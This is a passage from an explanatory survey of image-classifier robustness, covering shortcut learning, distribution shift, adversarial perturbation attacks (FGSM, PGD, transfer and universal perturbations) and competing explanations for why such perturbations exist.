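| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at those hospitals. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there were labeled "pneumonia". The lowest score, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

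Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues note that such a model might work well wherever doctors use chest tubes, yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Later X-ray classifiers had similar trouble. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources and poor on others. Performance can also drop within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) studied a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second one from the same place, which covered an overlapping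 period but ended about 11 months later. *RoentMod* (2025) made realistic alterations to real chest X-rays and found signs that current models that check for several diagnoses at once may still use shortcuts.

### Fifty networks with the same score

The hospital cue improves the ordinary test score, so most networks trained on those X-rays will tend to learn it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but rely on different cues. One of those models may use only the right cues, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

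D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary score did not predict its score on the corrupted images. Thirty copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, were more accurate on the corrupted images, but their scores still varied much more on some of them than on the ordinary test.

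The seed explains little of the drop. Pixelation lowered the networks' scores by about 56 points on average, and the seed typically changed that by only two or three. Underspecification is mainly a problem for someone who has to choose a model, because the ordinary test doesn't show which ones are better. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that again differed only in the seed. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. The results were weaker for a classifier of skin conditions, where chance could explain the variation among models for three of four skin types and the variation looked systematic only for the fourth.

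### Texture and shape

An ImageNet classifier could recognise a cat by its outline or its fur. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the images to people and four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

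Much of this difference came from the training pictures. Labelling ImageNet pictures does not require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and the right label was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the same kind of patch network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the right label was in its top five only 10.0% of the time. A normal ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures labelled the conflicting images by shape 81% of the time.

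ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights across the whole image. The experiment became the standard evidence that such networks are biased towards texture, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to its design in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The conflicting texture filled the background as well as the object, and it also introduced colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

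Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of cue at a time in ordinary photographs. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks kept. The last row gives results for a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

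| | Overall shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture reduced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell most when local shape was reduced, so Burgert and colleagues reject the idea of a texture bias. But by their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between the columns.

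The original test has other weaknesses. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that models get different shape scores when the texture covers only the object, although their knowledge of shape has not changed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that many of the conflicting images are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet label, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. On cleaner pictures that Kim and colleagues made, the figures were 46% and 63%. The shape score does not show such differences because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

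These results suggest that an ImageNet classifier with basic training depends much more than people do on small-scale detail, whether texture or local shape. It is wrong to say that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture, because the two ResNet-50s in the table have the same design, and modern training alone more than doubled the accuracy that remained after local shape was lost.

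### Training on one kind of noise

Adding a distortion to the training images can help a network with that distortion but not with a similar one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort images into 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on a particular distortion did better than people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise don't look very different to people.

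Training on a variety of distortions did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on all their distortions except one of the two kinds of noise, accuracy on the missing kind was only 11 to 14%. A network trained on that kind scored above 70%.

Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a high score on the older distortions may therefore reflect familiarity. They designed six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people. Average accuracy was much lower than on the older distortions, and models differed widely. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas in 2018 people had been ahead on nearly every distortion. This result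 covers only the six new distortions, some of which Li and colleagues chose because they are hard for people too.

### Why the remade ImageNet test was harder

Noise and mosaics are artificial, but ImageNet models also lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the remade ImageNet test set, which contained ordinary photographs from the same website and a similar period. Recht and colleagues found little sign that the drop came from researchers tuning their models too closely to the old test images over years of reuse. Such tuning should have made newer models improve less on the new images than on the old ones. They improved slightly more, by about 1.1 points for every point on the old test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

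The choice of photographs made a large difference to accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers about each candidate picture and recorded the share who thought it matched its label. In the main new test set, the average share was 73%, close to the original's 71%. When they used the pictures with the most agreement (93% on average), accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) adds that these shares are only estimates, and that errors in them biased the matching of the two sets. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from how Recht and colleagues chose the pictures.

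### Accuracy on the line

The orderly pattern in these results is common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models lay close to a straight line for several shifts, including satellite images from later years. For 219 ImageNet models on the remade test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. More training images or longer training moved a model along its line but not off it. For shifts like these, it makes sense to choose the model with the best score on ordinary images, even though every model scores lower on the shifted images.

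The lines are straightest when accuracies are converted to standard deviations of a bell curve, as in the earlier example of two breeds, where two standard deviations corresponded to 97.7%. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the images for each of two labels form a bell-shaped cloud. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

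shifted accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × ordinary accuracy,

with both accuracies in standard deviations. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 97.7% drops from 2 to 1.4 standard deviations, which is 91.9%. One with 84.1% drops from 1 to 0.7, which is 75.8%.

A random change to an image barely affects a linear classifier because the image can change in so many directions. With 150,528 input numbers, only about 1/388 of a typical random change lies along the one direction that affects the classifier. An opponent who knows the classifier can put the whole change in that direction and so alter the classification.

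The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained are consistent with this pattern. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different accuracies on the ordinary test, but these 50 scored almost the same on it, so their results could show only the scatter around a line.

### Where the line breaks

The pattern also fails for some shifts that no opponent has chosen. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models look for tumours in small pieces of tissue from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. When simple random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed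 a different one for photographs from wildlife cameras.

Shortcuts make accuracy especially hard to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted images without using their labels. The methods failed on datasets in which a misleading cue was strongly linked to the label in some subgroups, but worked on subgroups without such a link. A good average can also hide the problem, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes. If a shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of images, a classifier that gets 98% of those right and only 20% of the others is still 94% accurate overall.

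Extra training on the exceptions can help, but it may make a model worse at ordinary cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that answer questions about images got better at cases with misleading cues, but worse at ordinary cases, as their fine-tuning data included more of the misleading ones.

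## How a small perturbation changes the answer

Someone can deliberately fool a classifier with a much smaller change to the image than a different hospital or camera makes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

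### The definition and its norms

Let *x* be the pixel values of an image that a model labels correctly. An adversarial example is *x* + δ, where δ lists a change for each pixel value and meets three conditions:

1. The size of the change, written ‖δ‖, is at most ε.
2. The model gives *x* + δ a wrong label.
3. A person would still give *x* + δ the same label as *x*.

The altered values also have to stay between 0 and 1, or *x* + δ is not an image. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers rarely ask a person about each altered picture. Instead, they choose ε small enough that the third condition should hold for nearly every image, and check only the first two.

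The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the whole list of changes with one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also uses ℓ0, the number of pixels that differ. The table compares two changes to a 32 by 32 pixel colour image.

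| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

An ℓ2 budget treats these two changes as nearly equal, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the first and forbids the second. No norm matches what people notice. Shifting an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount, yet the image still looks the same.

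An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". Even targeted attacks can work with few changes. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered 4.02% of the input values on average and got the label they had chosen 97% of the time, while people still labelled the images correctly. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

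### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier takes 3,072 pixel values, and each weight in its cat score is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower that score the most by subtracting 8/255 from every value with a positive weight and adding 8/255 to every value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.00157, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 4.8.

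If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The sum of *n* such random terms is typically about √*n* times the size of one term, which here is √3072 × 0.00157, or about 0.09. Following the signs of the weights therefore has about √3072, or 55, times the effect of random signs, even though every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases.

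Suppose the cat score is 3 and the only other label, "dog", has a fixed score of 0. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 95%. The attacker's perturbation lowers this to 14%, while a random one typically changes it by less than half a percentage point.

If the weights on the *n* inputs have an average size of *m*, the best perturbation moves the score by ε*mn*, and a random one typically moves it by about ε*m*√*n*. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size as before, these shifts are 236 and 0.6. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is still 8/255, because that norm does not depend on how many values change.

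Random changes also have little effect on real networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 labels. For every image with a successful adversarial perturbation, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one in ℓ2 norm. Most images kept their correct label even at the largest size, where a person could have trouble recognising an aeroplane. A developer who tests a classifier with random noise could therefore easily conclude that it is stable when it is not.

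### Finding the perturbation

An attacker can read the best direction to change each pixel from the weights of a linear classifier, but has to search for it in a deep network, where the effect of each pixel depends on all the others. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen label. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss on the chosen label, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. This worked for every image they tried, but it was slow.

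Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. If the entries for three values are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.0001, the first and third values go up by ε and the second goes down by the same amount. Any value that ends up below 0 is set to 0, and any value above 1 is set to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss on the label they want the classifier to give and moves each value in the direction that lowers that loss.

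On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, this one step made a network with hidden layers misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost pure black and white.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the step than in random directions.

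The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so a long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
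2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. A random start might put it at 105. If the first two gradients both indicate an increase, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the third gradient indicates a decrease, because the rest of the image has changed, it goes back to 106.

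The tester chooses the number of steps and the starting point. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and ran the attack from three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image.

These choices affect how robust a model appears. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations, then attacked it with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. To see whether a better starting point would make the attack stronger, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts would not strengthen PGD much. A different kind of attack might still succeed more often, so researchers now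 often use AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks.

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest successful perturbation, and minimised

‖δ‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ),

where *f* is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the target label, or zero if the target is already ahead. If the scores are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 and the target is the third label, *f* is 6.8. The constant *c* sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the change, and the attack searches for the smallest *c* that works. Using scores instead of the cross-entropy loss helps because softmax probabilities hardly respond to small changes when a network is very confident, so the gradient is close to zero at the start. Among the seven versions of *f* that they compared, the best found perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst.

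### Attacking a model without seeing its weights

These methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack made with access to the weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and may see the model's scores, only its final label, or neither.

An attacker who cannot see the target model can compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Szegedy and colleagues discovered attack transfer when they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits. They computed perturbations on the first network and magnified them to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network then got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images,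 so the perturbations cannot depend only on quirks of one training set.

An attacker who can send images to the target and see the labels can train a better substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who labels synthetic images by querying the target, trains a substitute on them and uses the substitute to compute perturbations. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the perturbed images, one hosted by Amazon 96.19% and one hosted by Google 88.94%.

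Attacks transfer less reliably between very different networks, and their success depends heavily on the attack method. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-50, with a fairly large budget of 16/255, and tested them on other ImageNet networks. VGG-16 is convolutional, like ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, a quite different design. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified.

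| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | ViT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| The same method in ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

Taking ten small steps instead of one worked much better against ResNet-50 itself but worse against the other two networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the network the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. OPS, their most successful method against ViT, reduces this overfitting by combining gradients from many altered versions of the image.

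Getting a different network to give a particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. Against ViT, the success rate of OPS fell from 90.6% to 13.0% when the attack was targeted. Another method reached 41.5%.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations work better against other models if the attacker computes them on a substitute model trained to resist attacks. Older results from Mądry and colleagues fit this finding. Their resistant network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, but only 64.2% when they came from a separately trained resistant copy.

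### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can use the same perturbation on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single δ that would change a network's answer on most photographs. They started with δ at zero and went through 10,000 training images one by one. Whenever the network still gave an image its original label after they added δ, they calculated the smallest extra change that would alter the label, added it to δ and brought δ back within the budget.

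With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbation changed the network's answer for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. None of these images had been used to compute it. A perturbation computed for the network VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the answers from each of five other networks. All six networks are now old, and the figures count any changed answer, even if the original one was wrong. Still, they show that once someone has computed such a perturbation, they can use it by simply adding it to new images.

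### Stickers and projected patterns

All these attacks alter an image file. An attacker who can only alter an object can't control the camera's angle, its distance or the lighting, but can make changes as large as the object allows, so physical attacks often use a visible patch, which changes a small area by any amount. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses two well-known examples: stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign and patterned glasses that fool face recognition.

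*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes experiments that caused errors in distance instead of labels. These systems judge distance by comparing images from two cameras, and a repeated pattern can make them match the wrong parts. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a vehicle's perception system placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The weakness appeared in both conventional algorithms and AI models, and the striped pattern of an ordinary fence can cause the same error. The attack works in the physical world, but it exploits an ambiguity in the scene that has little to do with the tiny perturbations of the earlier experiments.

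### Cases that test the definition

If someone adds random noise to a photograph, stays within the budget and gets a wrong label by chance, the result meets all three conditions but lacks the intention that most definitions also require. This rarely happens because random changes have so little effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and a network still got 51% right. Its accuracy was zero on adversarial versions in which the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Noise strong enough to cause many errors is usually far over any sensible budget, and is better treated as a distribution shift.

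The definition does not cover meaningless images, because they have no original image with a right label. For example, an attacker can start from static and follow the gradient until a classifier gives "ostrich" a probability of 99%, although a person still sees only static. Carlini and Wagner likewise exclude sounds that a speech recogniser treats as commands but people cannot understand. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition that covers any input someone has designed to cause a mistake, which would include the static. Under the narrower definition, the classifier is still wrong, but its error is grouped with that of an animal classifier that has to choose an animal for a teapot.

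A stop sign with a sticker on it may or may not be an adversarial example. If people can still read the sign, it is one under a budget that limits the number of changed pixels, but not under a small ℓ∞ budget. If the sticker covers the sign with a picture of a different sign, people will misread it too, so it fails the third condition.

If people disagree about whether a blended image shows a cat or a dog, no label is clearly right, so an attack can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Too large a budget causes the same problem with ordinary photographs. If every pixel value may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues use this to criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. No classifier can recognise an object in a plain grey square, so the accuracy was that high only because the attack was weak.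 Experiments therefore need images with clear labels and budgets small enough that the labels stay clear after an attack.

### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object that most research on defences assumes an attacker who probably doesn't exist. In more than fifty of the papers they surveyed, the attacker gets a random test image and may change it only slightly. To see who might face this restriction, they sorted attackers by what the attacker must achieve and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

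| What the attacker has to do | Realistic example |
| --- | --- |
| Change a given image so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Change a given image but keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce anything that looks genuine to people | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition and guards |
| Produce anything with certain content | Sending an advertisement as an image to avoid a spam filter |
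| Produce anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the picture is cropped. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Users of "Not Hotdog", an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted pictures of its mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues also collected some of these, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

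Protection against small changes may also give no protection against larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change only the background, but by any amount, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing randomly placed lines across the digits also caused errors, half of the time within six attempts, and required no access to the weights. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images may even help an attacker who can submit unaltered pictures until one is mislabelled.

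Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 and 2018 papers, disagrees with part of this argument. A classifier's security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat its errors, as well as on how many it makes. The fast gradient sign method gives an attacker one specific altered version of each image, which an undefended model will very probably misclassify. If the perturbation also works on other models, the attacker can prepare it without access to the target. An image of a dachshund in a costume is less useful to an attacker because finding it takes luck or imagination.

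Goodfellow's reply makes small perturbations more relevant to security, but it still gives no example of an attacker who needs to be undetectable. The objection seems right about many of the security claims in this research. It has less force against using small perturbations to study what classifiers have learned, a purpose Gilmer and colleagues accept. Keeping the perturbations small helps such a study because any image close enough to a clear photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers can test a classifier on millions of new images without asking anyone to label them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem of this kind, and hoped that its solution would also work for harder problems. By 2018, the best defences against small perturbations had not carried over to other kinds of attack.

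## Why such perturbations exist

An attacker can use the gradient to find perturbations, but this does not explain why nearly every image has one. A full account would also have to explain why random changes are harmless and why attacks transfer between networks trained on different images. Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not agreed on one.

### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute such perturbations to the near-linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up. If they are right, one gradient step should work almost as well as many, and less linear networks should be harder to fool. Neither prediction has held up well. Against the resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD worked clearly better than one, so the network's loss must curve noticeably even within a budget of 8/255. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues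 (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

Linear classifiers aren't always fragile, either. One that separates black squares from white ones by their average brightness is very hard to fool. The linear cat classifier described earlier was easy to fool because of its particular weights, and linearity doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

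### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Another family of explanations starts from the number of pixel values in an image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2018 result by Gilmer and others, who showed that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples when the data lie on concentric spheres.

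In a simpler model by Sutton and colleagues, two balls of radius 1 have centres 0.1 apart, and each ball contains the points of one label. In three dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, and no rule could tell the labels apart. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat slice through its centre, so a flat boundary halfway between the two centres misclassifies fewer than 2 points in a million. But the points are only about 0.05 from that boundary. A push of length 0.1 straight towards it changes the answer for more than 99.999% of points, while a random push of the same length does so for at most about 3 in 100,000. A push that carries one point well past the boundary also changes the answer for nearly every other point with that label, much like the universal perturbations that fool a network on most photographs.

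Shafahi and others proved a more general result, which covers every possible classifier. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a certain label. Then an image with that label is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

1 − *U* · *e*^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε).

Here *U* is the peak density of the label's images, which is 1 if they fill the space of possible images evenly. If *U* is 1, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. That distance amounts to changing every value by 4.6/255 in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.7/255 in one of 224 by 224 pixels. Larger images should therefore be easier to attack, whatever the classifier.

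Real images do not fill the space evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of it a label takes up by fitting a box around all its pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about *e*^(−0.80 × 3,072). That makes *U* at least *e*^2,458, so the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is too large to be useful because two random points in the space are typically only 22.6 apart.

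The volume is a rough estimate, because the method needed some 30,000 pictures per label and the researchers had to make flipped, rotated and filtered copies of 300 originals. But the box would have to be larger by hundreds of powers of ten before the theorem applied to small perturbations. The boxes also took up a rapidly shrinking share of the space as the images got larger. So a robust classifier may be possible in principle, if images with different labels are also far enough apart.

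### Are larger images easier to attack?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested the prediction about image size. They shrank three collections of pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They used four network designs and trained each design either in the ordinary way or with one of three defences. For each network, they looked for the smallest distortion that would fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They measured distortion as the average squared change per pixel value.

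Larger images needed less distortion to fool a network. For the most robust network at each size, the distortion needed fell about 6-fold from the smallest to the largest pictures of food, and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures that the networks had to sort by the program that made them. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, also became easier, and the extra distortion they needed compared with untargeted attacks shrank.

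The direction of the trend fits the geometric explanation, but its size fits less well. The largest pictures have 480,000 values and the smallest 12,288. If the same ℓ2 distance were enough to fool a network at every size, the average squared change per value would fall 39-fold from the smallest pictures to the largest. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it fell 8-fold on the food pictures and 132-fold on the AI-generated ones. Measured by ℓ2 distance, the network was harder to fool on the largest food pictures, which took a perturbation of 0.91, than on the smallest, which took 0.41. The task matters as well as the number of pixels. Larger pictures also contain fine detail that shrinking removes, and a network may rely on that detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry or from the way networks work.

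### Too few training images

A classifier might also be fragile because it was trained on too little data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Schmidt and others (2018) in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55.

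For example, suppose each of 3,072 inputs averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. A linear classifier uses the 3,072 values from a single cat as its weights. A new cat then scores about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 800, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise from that one cat, and their average absolute value is about 3.1. An attacker who moves every input by 0.33 in whichever direction lowers the score can reduce it by about 3,100, which is enough to make the classifier call a typical cat a dog.

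Averaging 55 cats cuts the noise in each weight from 3.7 to 0.5, and the average size of the weights falls to about 1. The attacker now has to move every input by about 1, three times as far as before. Ordinary accuracy could hardly show this difference, because it was almost perfect from the start.

The explanation implies that more training images should make networks more robust, and adding artificially generated images to the training set has helped. Ilyas and colleagues point out that if perturbations only exploit noise that a network picked up from a small sample, they should contain nothing true about the label they imitate, so a second network should learn nothing useful from them.

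### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations contain real information about the label, because photographs are full of faint patterns that predict it but that people don't notice. Training rewards these patterns just as it rewards shortcuts, so a network learns them along with visible features such as ears and tails. Because the patterns are faint, an attacker can reverse one with a small change to the image.

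They call such patterns "non-robust features". A feature here is any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*, whether or not a network uses it. For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Suppose cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, and some measure of fine grain averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. The average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is then 0.3, so the feature is useful. If the attacker can shift the measure by 0.5 on any image, the average drops to −0.2, so the feature is not robust and, on average, indicates the wrong label.

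To show that these patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only guide to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for every training image, either at random or by taking the next label on the list, so that every bird becomes a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. Perturb the image with PGD until the network gives it the new label. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by 2.3/255.
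4. Store the perturbed image with its new label. To a person, the result is a collection of ordinary pictures with wrong labels.
5. Train a new network on this collection alone, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

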